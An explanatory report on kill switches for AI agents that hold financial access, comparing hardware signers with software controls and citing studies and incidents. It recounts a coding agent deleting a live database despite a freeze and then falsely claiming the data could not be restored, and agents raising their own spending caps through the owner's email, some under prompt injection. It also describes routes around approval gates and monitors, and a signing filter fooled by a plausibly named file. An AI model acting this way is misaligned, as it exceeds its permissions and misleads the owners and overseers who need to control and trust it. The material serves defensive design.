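# Hardware-signing off-switches for AI agents that control financial accounts

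## How an AI agent spends money and how a signature can stop it

A hardware-signing off-switch lets a person use a small physical device, which holds a secret key, to end an AI agent's power over an account. In some designs, the device must sign every payment the agent prepares. In others, the agent spends on its own, within limits, until the device signs an order that cancels its authority. Both count as off-switches, a term for any way a person can end an agent's power to act on an account. The idea comes from cryptocurrency, where owners have long kept their keys on such devices, and companies began applying it to AI agents in earnest in 2026.

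An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. A person gives it a goal, and it breaks the goal into steps, calls other programs (such as a search engine, a price feed or a payment service) to carry them out, reads the results and picks the next step. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes a mismatch when such a system handles money on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. The model can give different outputs for the same input and can fail in ways that are hard to predict, while the blockchain executes exactly what it receives and has no undo.

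### Four kinds of access

How much control the owner keeps depends on what the agent receives.

The bluntest way to let an agent spend money is to give it a private key, the long secret number that controls a blockchain account. Algithami classes the key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it has authority over the account. An owner who has pasted the key into an agent's settings cannot revoke the agent's copy. The owner can only move the money to a new account before the agent, or whoever has taken control of the agent, moves it.

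An API credential is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a bank, an exchange or a payment firm. An agent that uses one must go through the company to reach the money. The company can restrict the credential, for example by allowing it to read the balance but not make withdrawals, and can delete it on request.

An agent can also spend money through a logged-in session. A browser stays signed in after its owner has typed a password, and an agent that drives the browser inherits the login. To the website, the agent's clicks look much like the customer's. Ledger, a Paris company that makes widely used hardware wallets, states on its product page *Stay in control of your keys* that agents may reuse an open session but never start one. The person must start it with the device. This rule stops an agent from logging in on its own, but once a session is open, the agent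 can click "pay" without another press on the device.

The last payment method is the card. In *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), Ledger executive Ian Rogers notes that a card number was always a bearer token too, since anybody with the digits could spend, and that the industry responded by adding a check on the cardholder at the moment of purchase. The card networks now offer agents a substitute for the number. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes a version in which the customer approves instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the agent then pays with a digital credential limited by those instructions. Mastercard has offered a similar system for companies since June 2026. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, a business issues credentials to its own agents and sets spending limits that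 apply at the point of payment.

Of the four, only the private key comes with a signature check on every payment by default. With the other three, a company decides what counts as permission, so a signature from a person's device can stop a payment only if that company has agreed to check for one. According to The Block's *Ledger unveils Atom Android device with Solana Mobile integration* (2026), the crypto exchange Kraken is exploring whether customers could approve actions on the exchange with a Ledger device.

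### What a signature proves

A signature scheme uses two related numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to make a signature for a given message. The owner publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that signature but not to make a new one.

Suppose an agent drafts payment number 17, which sends 40 dollars to a bookshop. A public formula turns the draft into a single number called its fingerprint, which is 4 in this toy example. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The signer raises the fingerprint to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Since 4⁷ is 16,384, the remainder is 16, and this is the signature sent with the draft. The bank or network, which has never had the private key, raises 16 to the power 3 to get 4,096, then divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4. This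 matches the fingerprint, so the payment goes through.

Suppose someone changes the draft to 400 dollars in transit. The fingerprint changes, say to 5, but the old signature still yields 4, so the check fails and the payment stops. The payment also stops if the draft arrives without a signature. The payment number prevents anyone from submitting the same signed draft twice.

(This is a miniature of RSA, one of the older schemes. With numbers this small anyone could work out the 7 in a minute, so real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits. Bitcoin and Ethereum use different arithmetic, but the roles of the two keys are the same.)

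The check shows only that someone with the private key signed this exact draft, not that they meant to. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent* points out that Ethereum, the largest programmable blockchain, works on the assumption that whoever signs a transaction intended to sign it. That assumption was tolerable while people did the signing, but an agent might invent an address, or read "send 100" as 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, when its owner meant dollars. If the agent holds the key, its mistake carries a valid signature. The case for a hardware off-switch rests entirely on separating drafting from signing, so that the program that drafts a payment never signs it.

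### Signers, smart accounts and session keys

A hardware signer is a separate device that holds a private key and signs only after its holder takes a physical action, usually pressing a button or touching the device. Most people know it as a hardware wallet. Ledger renamed its products "signers" in October 2025 because, according to Cryptonews' *Ledger Unveils ‘Ledger Signers’ with New Nano Gen5, Announces Enterprise Multisig*, they now protect identity as well as money. Ledger's current models cost between 69 and 399 dollars.

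Many of these devices contain a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores the key and does the signing itself. The chip receives a draft transaction and returns a signature without releasing the key. Malicious software on the owner's laptop can therefore request a signature but cannot copy the key and make its own.

A smart account is a blockchain account run by a program that can set rules for who may spend what. For example, it can accept one key for every transaction and another only for small purchases, whereas an ordinary account has a single key with full control.

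That second key is a session key, a limited and usually short-lived key that lets an agent act on a smart account. Signet's *The Programmable Economy, Secured* describes one such arrangement, though it is an undated project page and so weak evidence of anything in use. The owner sets which programs the agent may call, how much it may spend and for how long. The account stores those rules on the blockchain, and a request outside them goes to the owner's Ledger device. Session keys also avoid the problem with private keys described above, because a smart account can stop accepting a key even though nobody can make the agent forget it.

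### Withholding approval and revocation

These parts allow two different off-switches, and people who write about "human control" of agents often run them together.

A person can stop an agent's payment by withholding approval or by revoking the agent's authority. In the first case, the agent drafts the payment, but no money moves until the person presses a button on the signing device. In the second, the agent can already move money within its limits until a button press cancels its authority. If the person does nothing, the payment is blocked in the first case and goes through in the second.

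Waiting for the owner's approval slows payments down, and how much that matters depends on the payment. Ledger suggests using its approval tool for a standing order to swap 200 dollars into bitcoin every Friday. This needs only 52 approvals a year, and a delay of some hours does little harm. Ledger also suggests an order to buy ether if the price falls 10% in a day. The agent can draft that trade within moments of the fall, but if the owner is asleep, the trade waits until they wake up, by which time the price may have risen or fallen further. The scheme is unworkable for very small payments. If an agent buys data at one cent a request, approving 1,000 requests at five seconds each takes the owner 83 minutes, for a total purchase of 10 dollars.

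Revocation takes only two presses, one to grant the agent authority and one to end it, but somebody has to notice that the agent has gone wrong. Suppose the agent has a limit of 500 dollars a day, a figure Ledger uses as an example. If an attacker gains control of the agent on Friday evening and the owner finds out on Monday morning, the attacker may have spent four days' allowances, or 2,000 dollars. The limit caps the loss each day until the owner revokes the agent's authority, which stops further spending but recovers none of the money already spent.

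In most serious proposals, the agent spends alone below a threshold and must ask the owner above it, which saves the owner's attention for the payments that could do harm. The owner still accepts some loss for speed below the threshold and some delay for safety above it. Rogers's argument that a threshold removes the supposed choice between autonomy and security therefore seems too strong.

### Who proposed what, and who sells it

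Signature controls on agent payments were modeled on the hardware wallet from the start. *Agent Payments with Ledger* (2026), a February hackathon project that was not an official Ledger product, had agents propose payments and a person approve them on the device. On 13 March, MoonPay (2026), a crypto payments firm, announced that users of its agent wallet could check and sign every transaction on a Ledger signer.

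That same month, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested something similar on the social network Farcaster. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Human-Verified AI Wallets for Crypto Transactions*, he would not trust a language model with transactions worth millions. For large sums, he wanted the AI to propose a plan, a program on the user's own machine to simulate the result, and the user to check both the action and its simulated outcome before confirming by hand. The user could then stop a transfer by withholding approval, but only if the sum was large. The reported workflow doesn't call for a separate device, so Buterin's support for human confirmation doesn't necessarily extend to hardware signing.

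Ledger's glossary entry *Kill Switch* (14 March 2026) defines the term as a physical button press on a hardware signer that revokes every permission a rogue agent holds. The card networks were working on a related problem. That same month, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It creates a signed record that, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, links the consumer's identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction.

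Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026), dated 14 April, scheduled a set of products for the remaining quarters of the year. The first big delivery was Agent Stack, a free toolkit that lets agents read balances and draft transactions for a person to approve on the device. Ledger opened a preview on 10 June (Ledger, 2026) and launched the toolkit on 16 July. The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) called the approach relatively conservative and noted that some rival wallets already let bots act alone within rules the user sets.

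Many of these proposals come from companies with something to sell. Ledger makes signers and plans to sell a phone-like model for 899 dollars in 2027. The Block reports that it is also said to be exploring a stock market listing at more than 4 billion dollars. MoonPay sells the wallet that the signer protects, and Mastercard and American Express make money from card payments. These interests don't make the argument for separate hardware wrong, but they are a reason to check the vendors' assurances against events. When Ledger released a new model in October 2025, its chief executive, Pascal Gauthier, said that no device in the series had ever been hacked. A year later, thieves bought genuine Ledger devices, fitted them with spyware implants and sold them through resellers in South-east Asia. The Straits Times' *Ledger unveils US$899 smartphone-like device after US$90 million crypto theft*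 cites an outside estimate of more than 90 million dollars in losses. Ledger maintains that the attackers did not compromise its own systems or devices.

The April schedule can also be set against what Ledger had on offer by the start of December.

| Roadmap item | Due | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line wallet and skills for coding agents | April–June | Out: preview on 10 June, launch on 16 July |
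| Agent Identity (an identity for each agent, anchored in hardware) | April–June | Absent from the tools that Ledger lists for developers |
| Agent Intents (a queue of proposals for approval on the device) | July–September | Out since 15 October, about two weeks late |
| Agent Policies (limits within which the agent acts alone) | July–September | Absent from the developer list |
| Proof of Human (evidence that a real person stands behind an agent) | October–December | Absent from the developer list, with a month of the quarter left |

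The release dates are less clear than a table suggests. Ledger (2026) announced on 15 October that Agent Intent was available for compatible signers, but eight days later its shop page still listed both intents and policies as "coming soon". In July, Rogers had invited customers to ask for early access to intents, policies and Proof of Human, so a few may have used tools that were never publicly listed. On policies, The Block quotes a Ledger spokesperson as saying only that users "would be able" to let an agent move sums under 100 dollars without asking.

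The missing policies matter because the kill switch that Ledger defined in March cancels delegated authority, and the tools on that list delegate none. In late November, Ledger's developer pages required physical confirmation of every transaction that an agent proposed through these tools, which is the strictest form of withholding approval. An individual customer who used them therefore had nothing for the kill switch to revoke. Companies may be better placed, since Rogers describes an enterprise product, then seven years old, that automatically signs requests that satisfy rules a person has set with a hardware device.

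## Where software-only kill switches fail

Business software companies also offer software-only kill switches for AI agents. These consist entirely of programs and online credentials, with no handheld device. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, lists several kinds: a manual button on a dashboard, a hard stop that cuts all of an agent's connections and keys, a quarantine that suspends one task, and a circuit breaker that trips automatically when, for example, spending passes a set level.

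What the switch acts on matters more when the agent can spend money. A switch can stop the agent's program, cancel its credentials, hold its actions until a person approves them, or cap its spending. Each option leaves something running or something the agent could get around.

### Stopping the program

The simplest switch ends the agent's process, meaning the running copy of its program. A stopped agent drafts no more payments, but the payment token that a bank or wallet company issued to it still works until the token expires or somebody cancels it. An attacker who copied the token before the shutdown can spend with it while the agent is off. Payments that the agent scheduled through another service also go ahead, and any second copy of the agent on another server keeps working.

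The switch also cannot recall requests the agent has already sent. PolicyLayer sells a gateway that an agent's requests pass through on their way to other services. Its switch blocks the agent's next request, but the company acknowledges that the switch cannot stop requests the gateway has already forwarded. A payment among them may still go through.

Stopping a process can also be slow and disruptive. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that connects business systems, argues that shutting down the shared environment where a company's agents run takes several minutes and stops the healthy agents too. MuleSoft sells an alternative, so it has a reason to stress these problems. But an agent that pays once a second would make 300 payments in five minutes.

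### Cancelling the credentials

A switch that cancels an agent's credentials acts more directly on its access to money. Many services admit programs by access token, a temporary string that a login system issues after checking who is asking. Okta, a large provider of login systems, sells a product that issues and controls these tokens for AI agents. In March, Okta (2026) promised that customers could "instantly revoke all access tokens" of an agent that strayed from its task.

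In a support article that was current in June 2026, Okta described its kill switch for AI agents as a manual, three-step procedure. An administrator had to disable the agent's record, then the linked application, then the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The agent could then get no new tokens, but those it already held stayed valid until they expired or the administrator revoked them. If tokens last an hour and the administrator finishes the three steps ten minutes after the agent's last login but doesn't revoke its token, the agent can keep using it for another 50 minutes.

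An administrator can revoke the old tokens in a fourth step, so the promise and the instructions are compatible. But "instantly" then depends on someone noticing the problem and remembering all four steps. Okta offered no automatic trigger at that point, though it planned one. It advised customers who needed a fast response to set up their own alerts and keep a written procedure. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a comparable control, a policy that blocks new tokens for agents, and recommends running it first in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked.

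MuleSoft says its product cancels an agent's tokens and shuts off its other credentials as soon as an operator kills the agent, and that the kill order stands "even if the agent tries to evade it". The operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and can give the order from a chat program such as Slack.

MuleSoft's product manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower switch, which blocks an agent's identity at each model proxy, a relay that carries the agent's requests to a language model. Customers have to install the blocking rule on every proxy separately, and the feature works only on gateways they run themselves. A detection program can flag an agent, but the agent keeps running until a person reviews the flag and confirms the block.

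An agent cut off from its language model cannot choose its next step, but a program it wrote earlier can keep making payments without the model. The manual also doesn't describe cancelling card credentials or wallet keys that the agent holds outside the gateway, or copies it has passed to helper agents. MuleSoft lets customers keep credentials in a separate vault and release them only at the moment of use. This would narrow the gap, but only for credentials kept in the vault.

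### Asking a person first

Many agent programs have an approval gate, where an action waits until a person approves it, usually in a dialog. In *I-HITL*, a paper from Cornell Tech and Yale, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) point out that in common coding tools the approval is only a signal from one program to another on the same computer. An agent with enough control of that computer can send the signal itself or turn the gate off. They accept that software restrictions prevent this in many cases, but consider them a weak foundation for security.

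Some users don't have even a confirmation dialog and rely on a written instruction telling the agent to ask first. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a freeze on all changes, and his instructions told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

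The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. The agent's statement that it had "panicked", which press reports emphasized, is poor evidence of the cause because the agent had just given a false account of the recovery tools.

Replit's setup offers a simpler explanation. The freeze was text in a conversation, and the database accepted the agent's commands whether or not anyone had approved them. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was using one database for previews, testing and the live product. Lemkin complained on 20 July that users had no way to enforce a freeze. By his account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted the complaint.

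Much of this story comes from one customer's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit's remedy was also software. It now separates the development database from the live one, so changes made during development do not directly alter live data. The incident involved no money, but an owner makes the same mistake by telling an agent to ask before spending more than $100 and then giving it a card without that limit.

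### Capping what the agent can spend

A spending policy sets how much an agent may pay, to whom, in what currency and when. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, it can bind the agent, because the wallet company refuses any payment that breaks it. The weak point is the procedure for changing the policy.

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, sells wallets for AI agents. The owner can cap spending per transaction, day, week and month. To confirm a change, Circle emails the owner a one-time code. Circle protects the wallet's key better, by splitting it into shares that are never exposed to the agent. But an agent that can't copy the key may still be able to raise its own cap if it has access to the owner's email.

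Breckenridge and colleagues tested whether agents would do this. They gave ten models a wallet holding 10 USDC (about 10 dollars) and access to the owner's email account, a common arrangement for personal assistants. The agents were asked to pay three one-cent invoices, but the wallet had a cap of one cent a day. The prompt did not mention the cap, but it told the agent to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints.

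Each model attempted the task 20 times, with no attacker present. Nine of the ten raised their own cap in at least one run. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to raise it. It paid invoices up to the cap and reported the rest to the user.

Models counted as raising their cap if they did so in "at least one run", but some did so far more often than others. Opus 5.5 did not raise its cap in any of its 20 runs, but a model that did so in one run out of ten, on average, would still have a 12% chance of the same result (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). More capable models did not reliably behave better. An owner who switches to a newer model could find that the cap had held only because the old model happened to respect it.

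The test may overstate how readily agents would break a realistic limit. A cap of one cent a day looks like a mistake, and agents might be less willing to break a cap of 500 dollars. In one published run, Claude Sonnet 5 told the user that it had raised the limits because the "default policy" had blocked even tiny payments, and offered to reverse the change. The prompt also told the agents that they were working without human supervision, which may have discouraged them from asking first. But the owner's limit should hold even when an agent mistakes it for a default.

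The researchers also tried prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and treats as an instruction. When the inbox contained a message urging the agent to pay the invoices and raise the cap if necessary, seven models did so, fewer than with no attacker. Some models recognized the message as suspicious and turned to the user. In a third test, the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, and the attacker sent emails posing as the user. Five of the ten models raised the cap and paid the attacker in at least one run. They were mainly Qwen and DeepSeek models, while the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because someone with no right to control the account gets the agent to use its own authority over it.

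The team reported its results to Circle on 22 September 2026. In May, Circle's instructions had presented inbox access more as a feature than a danger, telling customers that an agent with such access could log in for them and perform every wallet operation. The October version tells customers to enter the code themselves and never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email account, because anyone who can read the code can change the spending policy. Between the two versions, Circle also lengthened a login session from 7 days to 28.

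The warning is sensible, but it leaves the procedure unchanged and relies on owners to keep the inbox out of the agent's reach. Breckenridge and colleagues want Circle to require approval through something the agent cannot control. They offer a formal proof that no arrangement without such a trusted device can guarantee a person's consent. They have also built their own prototype, which gives them a stake in the conclusion, though not in how the ten models behaved.

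Most of the agents in the Circle result were finishing the job the user gave them, so the result can be explained without a motive to resist shutdown. Other researchers have studied whether models resist being shut down.

### What software does better

A software kill switch is fast and, unlike a hardware signer, doesn't need a person who is awake and within reach of it. OW-KAI Technologies' *Agent Kill-Switch* (2026) claims to shut an agent down in under 500 milliseconds. This is the vendor's own figure, but it is plausible because a gateway only has to look up one entry in a list before refusing a request, which can take a few milliseconds.

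Software can also stop many agents at once. MintMCP, another gateway company, has a single toggle that rejects all of an organization's gateway traffic from the next request onward. If each of 1,000 agents needed its own button press on a device, stopping them all would take a person more than an hour. The toggle does not stop an agent that reaches its bank by another route.

Software stops are also easy to reverse. MuleSoft argues that operators hesitate to trigger an emergency stop when the evidence is unclear, and that they will act sooner if a false alarm means losing only a few seconds of work. This seems right, provided the agent can't obtain the operator's login and restore itself.

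A software switch can trigger itself, but companies disagree about how much to automate shutdown. MuleSoft warns that a rogue agent can overspend faster than a human notices, yet insists that a person should decide whether to stop it. OpenAI is moving toward automatic shutdown. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, its staff must pause a flagged agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that can send money in seconds could make many transfers in that time. Axios also reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous" shutdown for severe cases.

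An automatic switch also has to recognize bad behavior, and monitoring programs often miss it. Axios cites a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. A spending cap avoids this problem because it doesn't have to judge the agent's behavior. If the limit is 500 dollars a day, the server blocks anything above that, whether the agent has been hacked, has misread its instructions or is buying exactly what its owner wants.

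### Flaws of software and flaws of placement

The worst failures above, in the Replit and Circle cases, happened because the agent could reach either what the control was supposed to protect or the means of changing the control, not because the control was software. TechTarget advises companies to keep a kill switch outside the agent's own reasoning. This is good advice because owners cannot tell in advance which agents will respect a limit, though TechTarget's claim that an agent able to ignore a stop command will do so is too strong, given how Opus 5.5 behaved.

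Suppose a company keeps its spending caps on a server that accepts only payment requests from the agent. Administrators log in from other computers, and confirmation codes go to an inbox that no agent can open. Even without a hardware signer, the agent could not raise its cap the way the models did in the Circle test.

| Failure | Would a well-isolated server prevent it? | Would a hardware signer prevent it? |
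|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores an instruction to ask first | Yes, if the server refuses unapproved payments | Yes, if the account requires a signature |
| The agent raises its own cap | Yes, as long as the inbox and login stay out of its reach | Yes, if only the device can change the cap |
| Old tokens still work after the stop | Only if every payment passes a fresh check | Only if every payment needs a new signature |
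| Monitoring misses a bad payment | No, unless the payment also breaks a cap | Only if a person checks each payment and spots it |
| A network fault blocks the order to stop | Only if the agent loses its access when contact fails | Yes for withheld approval, no for revocation |

The network fault in the last row can leave a malfunctioning agent running even after its operator presses the button. TechTarget recommends locking or restricting an agent that loses contact with its controller. Engineers call this design fail-closed because a fault blocks the action. Withholding approval already works this way, since an unsigned payment never leaves the account. An order to revoke, however, has no effect until it arrives, whether it comes from a web page or a hardware signer.

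Isolation can fail too. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But the more common problem is that many owners have no isolated setup. A company can give its administrators separate computers, while a person who runs an agent on a laptop probably reads email and logs in to the wallet on the same machine. Even if the wallet company's server is secure, the owner's orders reach it through that laptop. An agent that controls the laptop can send orders with a valid login and a correct code, and the server cannot distinguish them from the owner's. The owner could confirm changes on a separate phone or with a security key, but the switch would then no longer be software-only.

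## Approving each payment on a signing device

In the strictest designs, the owner signs each payment separately on a device. The agent wallet that MoonPay (2026) connected to Ledger signers works this way, and so does Ledger's own Agent Stack.

### One payment from draft to network

Suppose an owner asks an agent to send 0.1 ether to a friend. The agent uses Ledger's command-line wallet, a program that takes typed commands. The owner has connected a Ledger signer to the computer by USB and unlocked the signer.

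The agent drafts the payment by typing a command with the sending account, the recipient's address and the amount. The wallet requires a currency with every amount, so the agent cannot enter "100" without specifying, for example, ether or dollars. An agent that has misunderstood its owner can still type "100 ETH". The agent can also do a dry run, which estimates the fee without involving the device.

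The wallet program passes the draft to the signer and waits. The signer's screen shows the type of operation and the network, then the sender, the amount, the recipient and the fee. These details come from the draft, not from what the agent told the owner. If the agent wrote "paying your friend" in the chat but put a stranger's address in the draft, the screen shows the stranger's address.

The owner approves the payment on a touchscreen model by holding a finger on a marked area for two seconds. The secure element then signs the draft and returns the signature to the computer. The computer broadcasts the signed payment, and the network checks the signature against the account's public key before moving the money.

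Ledger's *Signing transactions and messages*, a guide for app designers, tells them to end the signing process with the words "Transaction signed", because the device gets no report of whether the payment reached the network. The agent's computer, which sends the signed payment to the network, can delay it but cannot change it. On Ethereum, a signed payment stays valid until the account completes another payment with the same sequence number (nonce), so the payment may still go through even if the owner sees an error after approving it.

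A single task can also require several signatures. To swap tokens on some exchanges, the owner first signs a permission for the exchange's program to take the token being sold, then signs the swap itself. If the permission covers more than the swap needs, the program may be able to take the rest later without another approval on the device.

### Refusal, silence and a pulled cable

The owner can reject a payment from any screen, with a second tap to confirm. The agent's software then receives an error, and the agent can submit the same payment again. The owner must approve every signature, even while the device stays connected. But an owner who has to keep refusing may eventually approve out of fatigue.

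The device signs nothing unless the owner acts. MoonPay advises users whose signing request has timed out to check the Ledger's screen, where the prompt may still be showing. Someone who returns later and accepts the prompt could approve a payment that the agent has already reported as failed. Delay can also spoil a trade, since the quoted price in Ledger's example of a swap lasts 30 seconds.

| Event | What the agent's software receives | Can the payment still go through? |
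|---|---|---|
| The person rejects it | An error | Only if the agent asks again and the person approves |
| The person does nothing | No answer, then perhaps a timeout | Possibly, if the person later approves a prompt still on the screen |
| The device is locked | An error, for most commands | Only after the person unlocks the device and approves |
| Someone unplugs the device before the press | A lost connection | Only after someone reconnects it and the person approves a new request |
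| Someone unplugs the device after the computer has the signature | The signature | Yes |

Any fault in the table that occurs before the signature reaches the computer blocks the payment, so the design is fail-closed up to that point. Pulling the cable after that does not stop the payment.

### What the agent can do without a press

With Ledger's wallet, the agent can, without the device, read balances and past transactions, look up tokens, compare swap prices and check investment returns. Ledger describes these commands as safe even for an untrusted agent. They cannot move money, though an attacker who controls the agent could learn how much the owner has and who they pay.

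The agent needs the device to send money, make a swap, or move funds into or out of an investment. Receiving money normally involves the device too, so that the owner can compare the address on its screen with the one on the computer. The agent can skip this comparison by setting one option. Malicious software could then show the owner a thief's address, and the next customer's payment would go to the thief.

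How well Ledger protects an owner's secrets depends on which of its encryption tools the owner uses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ledger launches Agent Stack to keep AI agents away from crypto keys* (2026), the company said that nobody could reach those secrets without a physical confirmation, even if an attacker had compromised the agent's software. One of the kit's new device apps encrypts secrets so that nobody can read them unless a signer is plugged in. But the command-line wallet's encryption tool, Key Ring, needs the device only for setup. After that, Ledger's documentation says, it decrypts files with a network connection and no device. If the owner has set up the computer to supply the Key Ring password automatically, a compromised agent could decrypt a stored bank or exchange credential without a physical confirmation.

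MoonPay also separates reading from paying. Its wallet program stores only addresses from the Ledger, which is enough to check balances, and sends every swap and transfer to the device for approval. The agent can still invent an address, and a person can approve the payment without checking it. MoonPay therefore overstates the protection when it says in its March announcement that there is "no risk" that the agent will hallucinate and misuse the funds.

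The press also protects only the hardware wallet. MoonPay's program lists hardware and software wallets together, and the agent chooses one by name in each command. If an owner keeps $5,000 in a Ledger wallet and $500 in a software wallet that the agent can use, the agent can spend the $500 without a press.

### Approving from a queue

The USB cable is inconvenient when the agent runs on a remote server. Ledger designed Agent Intent for remote agents, and it queues requests instead of sending them live.

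Ledger's *wallet-cli-usage*, a set of instructions for agents, explains how an agent enrolls. Its program creates its own key pair, prints a link for the owner, and by default waits up to 30 minutes for them to approve the enrollment. Once approved, the agent can propose payments on Ethereum and Solana, and swaps on Ethereum. The owner later reviews the queue and signs or rejects each proposal with the Ledger device. The agent can check the outcome, and it can withdraw a proposal until the owner signs it.

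The agent's key identifies the agent as the source of a proposal and gives it no control over the account. A thief who took over the server could fill the queue with false proposals in the agent's name, but would still need the owner to approve one.

Ledger describes these tools as early in development and supplies them without a warranty. The kit also includes instructions for coding agents to add Ledger signers to other companies' apps. Ledger makes the developers of those apps responsible for keeping the on-device confirmation, so the Ledger name on an app does not guarantee that every payment needs a press on the device.

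### Who enforces the decision

razashariff, in *AI Agents Have Hands. Here Is the Off Switch*, presented a different device in June 2026. AgentBee is a small hardware key with its own screen, on which a person approves an agent's critical actions. It was still unfinished, with a waiting list for testers, so the only evidence of how it works comes from its maker.

A program on the agent's computer sorts each action by risk. It allows reading without approval. The person approves routine changes with a quick tap on the device, but must use a deliberate hold to approve payments and other serious actions, such as deleting a live database. If the person doesn't answer or the device is unplugged, the program blocks the action.

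This prevents a stray tap from approving a payment. But the gestures swap meanings between tiers. A hold refuses a minor action and approves a serious one, so a person who misjudges the tier could approve a payment they meant to refuse.

For each approval, the device signs a receipt with a key that, according to the maker, never leaves the device. Each receipt records the action, its scope, the risk tier and the time. The receipts form a chain, so anyone who checks it can tell if somebody has altered or removed one. But an action that doesn't go through AgentBee leaves no receipt, so an intact chain does not prove that the agent did nothing else.

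AgentBee prevents an attacker from clicking to approve a request, which an ordinary approval dialog does not, but the program that acts on the answer still runs on the agent's computer. One published example guards Git, the program most developers use to share code, with a script that runs before each upload. Git has a standard option to skip such scripts, so an agent that can run its own Git commands could upload code without approval.

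The same gap affects payments. The maker's sample log shows a refused payment through Stripe, a payment processor. But Stripe acts on requests that carry the customer's API credential without checking for a signature from AgentBee, so an agent that can read the credential can send the payment to Stripe directly.

With MoonPay and Ledger, the owner can withhold approval of a payment even if the agent's computer is compromised. An attacker could rewrite the wallet program and remove every prompt, but the network would still reject the payment because it lacked a valid signature. This holds only if the device contains the sole key to the account. Ledger's developer page suggests using its tools to pause a trading bot until the owner confirms on a signer. If that bot keeps its own key to the account, only software on the bot's computer enforces the pause, and the bot can trade without the owner's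 confirmation.

A gate on the agent's computer is still useful against honest mistakes. When Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, it used ordinary commands that a gate could have held. The gate is weaker against an agent that looks for a way around it, as nine of ten models did in a test by Breckenridge and colleagues when they raised their own spending caps. An owner can strengthen the gate by moving the payment credential to a separate computer that pays only after the device approves.

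Banks and payment firms could also check approvals themselves. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a receipt format in which the approver's key signs a fingerprint of one exact action before it happens. If a bank refused any payment without such a receipt, the approver's press on the device would be as binding as a wallet signature. The paper is an individual proposal to the internet's main standards body, not an agreed standard.

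### Why a key in hardware is not yet an approval

Some secure hardware has no button for a person to approve each signature. A TPM, a security chip found in most modern PCs, can sign whatever an authorized program sends it, so an agent with access to one can get signatures without copying the key.

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), Sambrook and Sovio, of Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, treat this as a confused deputy problem. The chip has full authority to sign and no way to distinguish a request that the owner wanted from one that an attacker planted in the agent's reading. They put five layers of control around the key:

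1. The operator registers each agent in advance, and the system ignores requests from any other.
2. Each conversation gets a short session, which records the user's exact request before the agent reads anything from outside. In the tests, a session lasted 300 seconds and allowed 15 signatures.
3. Fixed rules check that the agent is using a permitted tool, is within its quota, has not taken in outside material, and is asking to sign the right document, if the operator has specified one.
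4. A second language model compares the user's request with the proposed action, then approves it, blocks it or refers it to a person.
5. The hardware signs, without releasing the key.

Before the agent starts work, the operator computes the document's SHA-256 hash, a standard kind of digital fingerprint, and registers it with a command that the agent cannot use. When the agent later asks for a signature, the system hashes whatever the agent has submitted and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it refuses in under a millisecond.

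Sambrook and Sovio tested the system with three models. They ran each combination of three signing tasks and four attacks four times per model, for 144 runs in total. All four attacks used planted text. Three were meant to make the agent sign the wrong file, and the fourth was meant to make it reveal the private key. The attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the protections and never succeeded with them.

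With the key still in the keystore and only the other layers turned off, attacks involving the wrong file succeeded in 18 of 108 runs. This is the study's clearest evidence that protecting a key is not the same as getting a person's approval. Key theft succeeded in 8 of 36 runs when the key was in an ordinary file and in none when there was no file to read.

The fall to zero is less surprising, because the hash check is designed to reject a substituted document. The runs mainly confirm that the program works as intended. The 18.1% figure also doesn't describe agents in general. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, and they left out a fourth model because it had resisted all but one of 48 attacks.

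### When the second model is the only guard

The study's more useful result comes from further tests of the language-model filter in the fourth layer, for which the researchers turned off the hash check and the rule that refers uncommitted requests to a person. In these tests, a malicious tool description steered the agent toward the wrong file. The user had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", and when the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", the filter stopped the attack in all 60 runs.

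The researchers then renamed the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". The filter never blocked it in 60 runs, and the attack succeeded 44 times, compared with 45 with no filter. The filter has access to the file's name and size but not its contents, so an attacker can defeat it by choosing a plausible name. Similar filters for payments would probably have trouble blocking a thief's account labeled "Roofer, new account", though the study did not test this.

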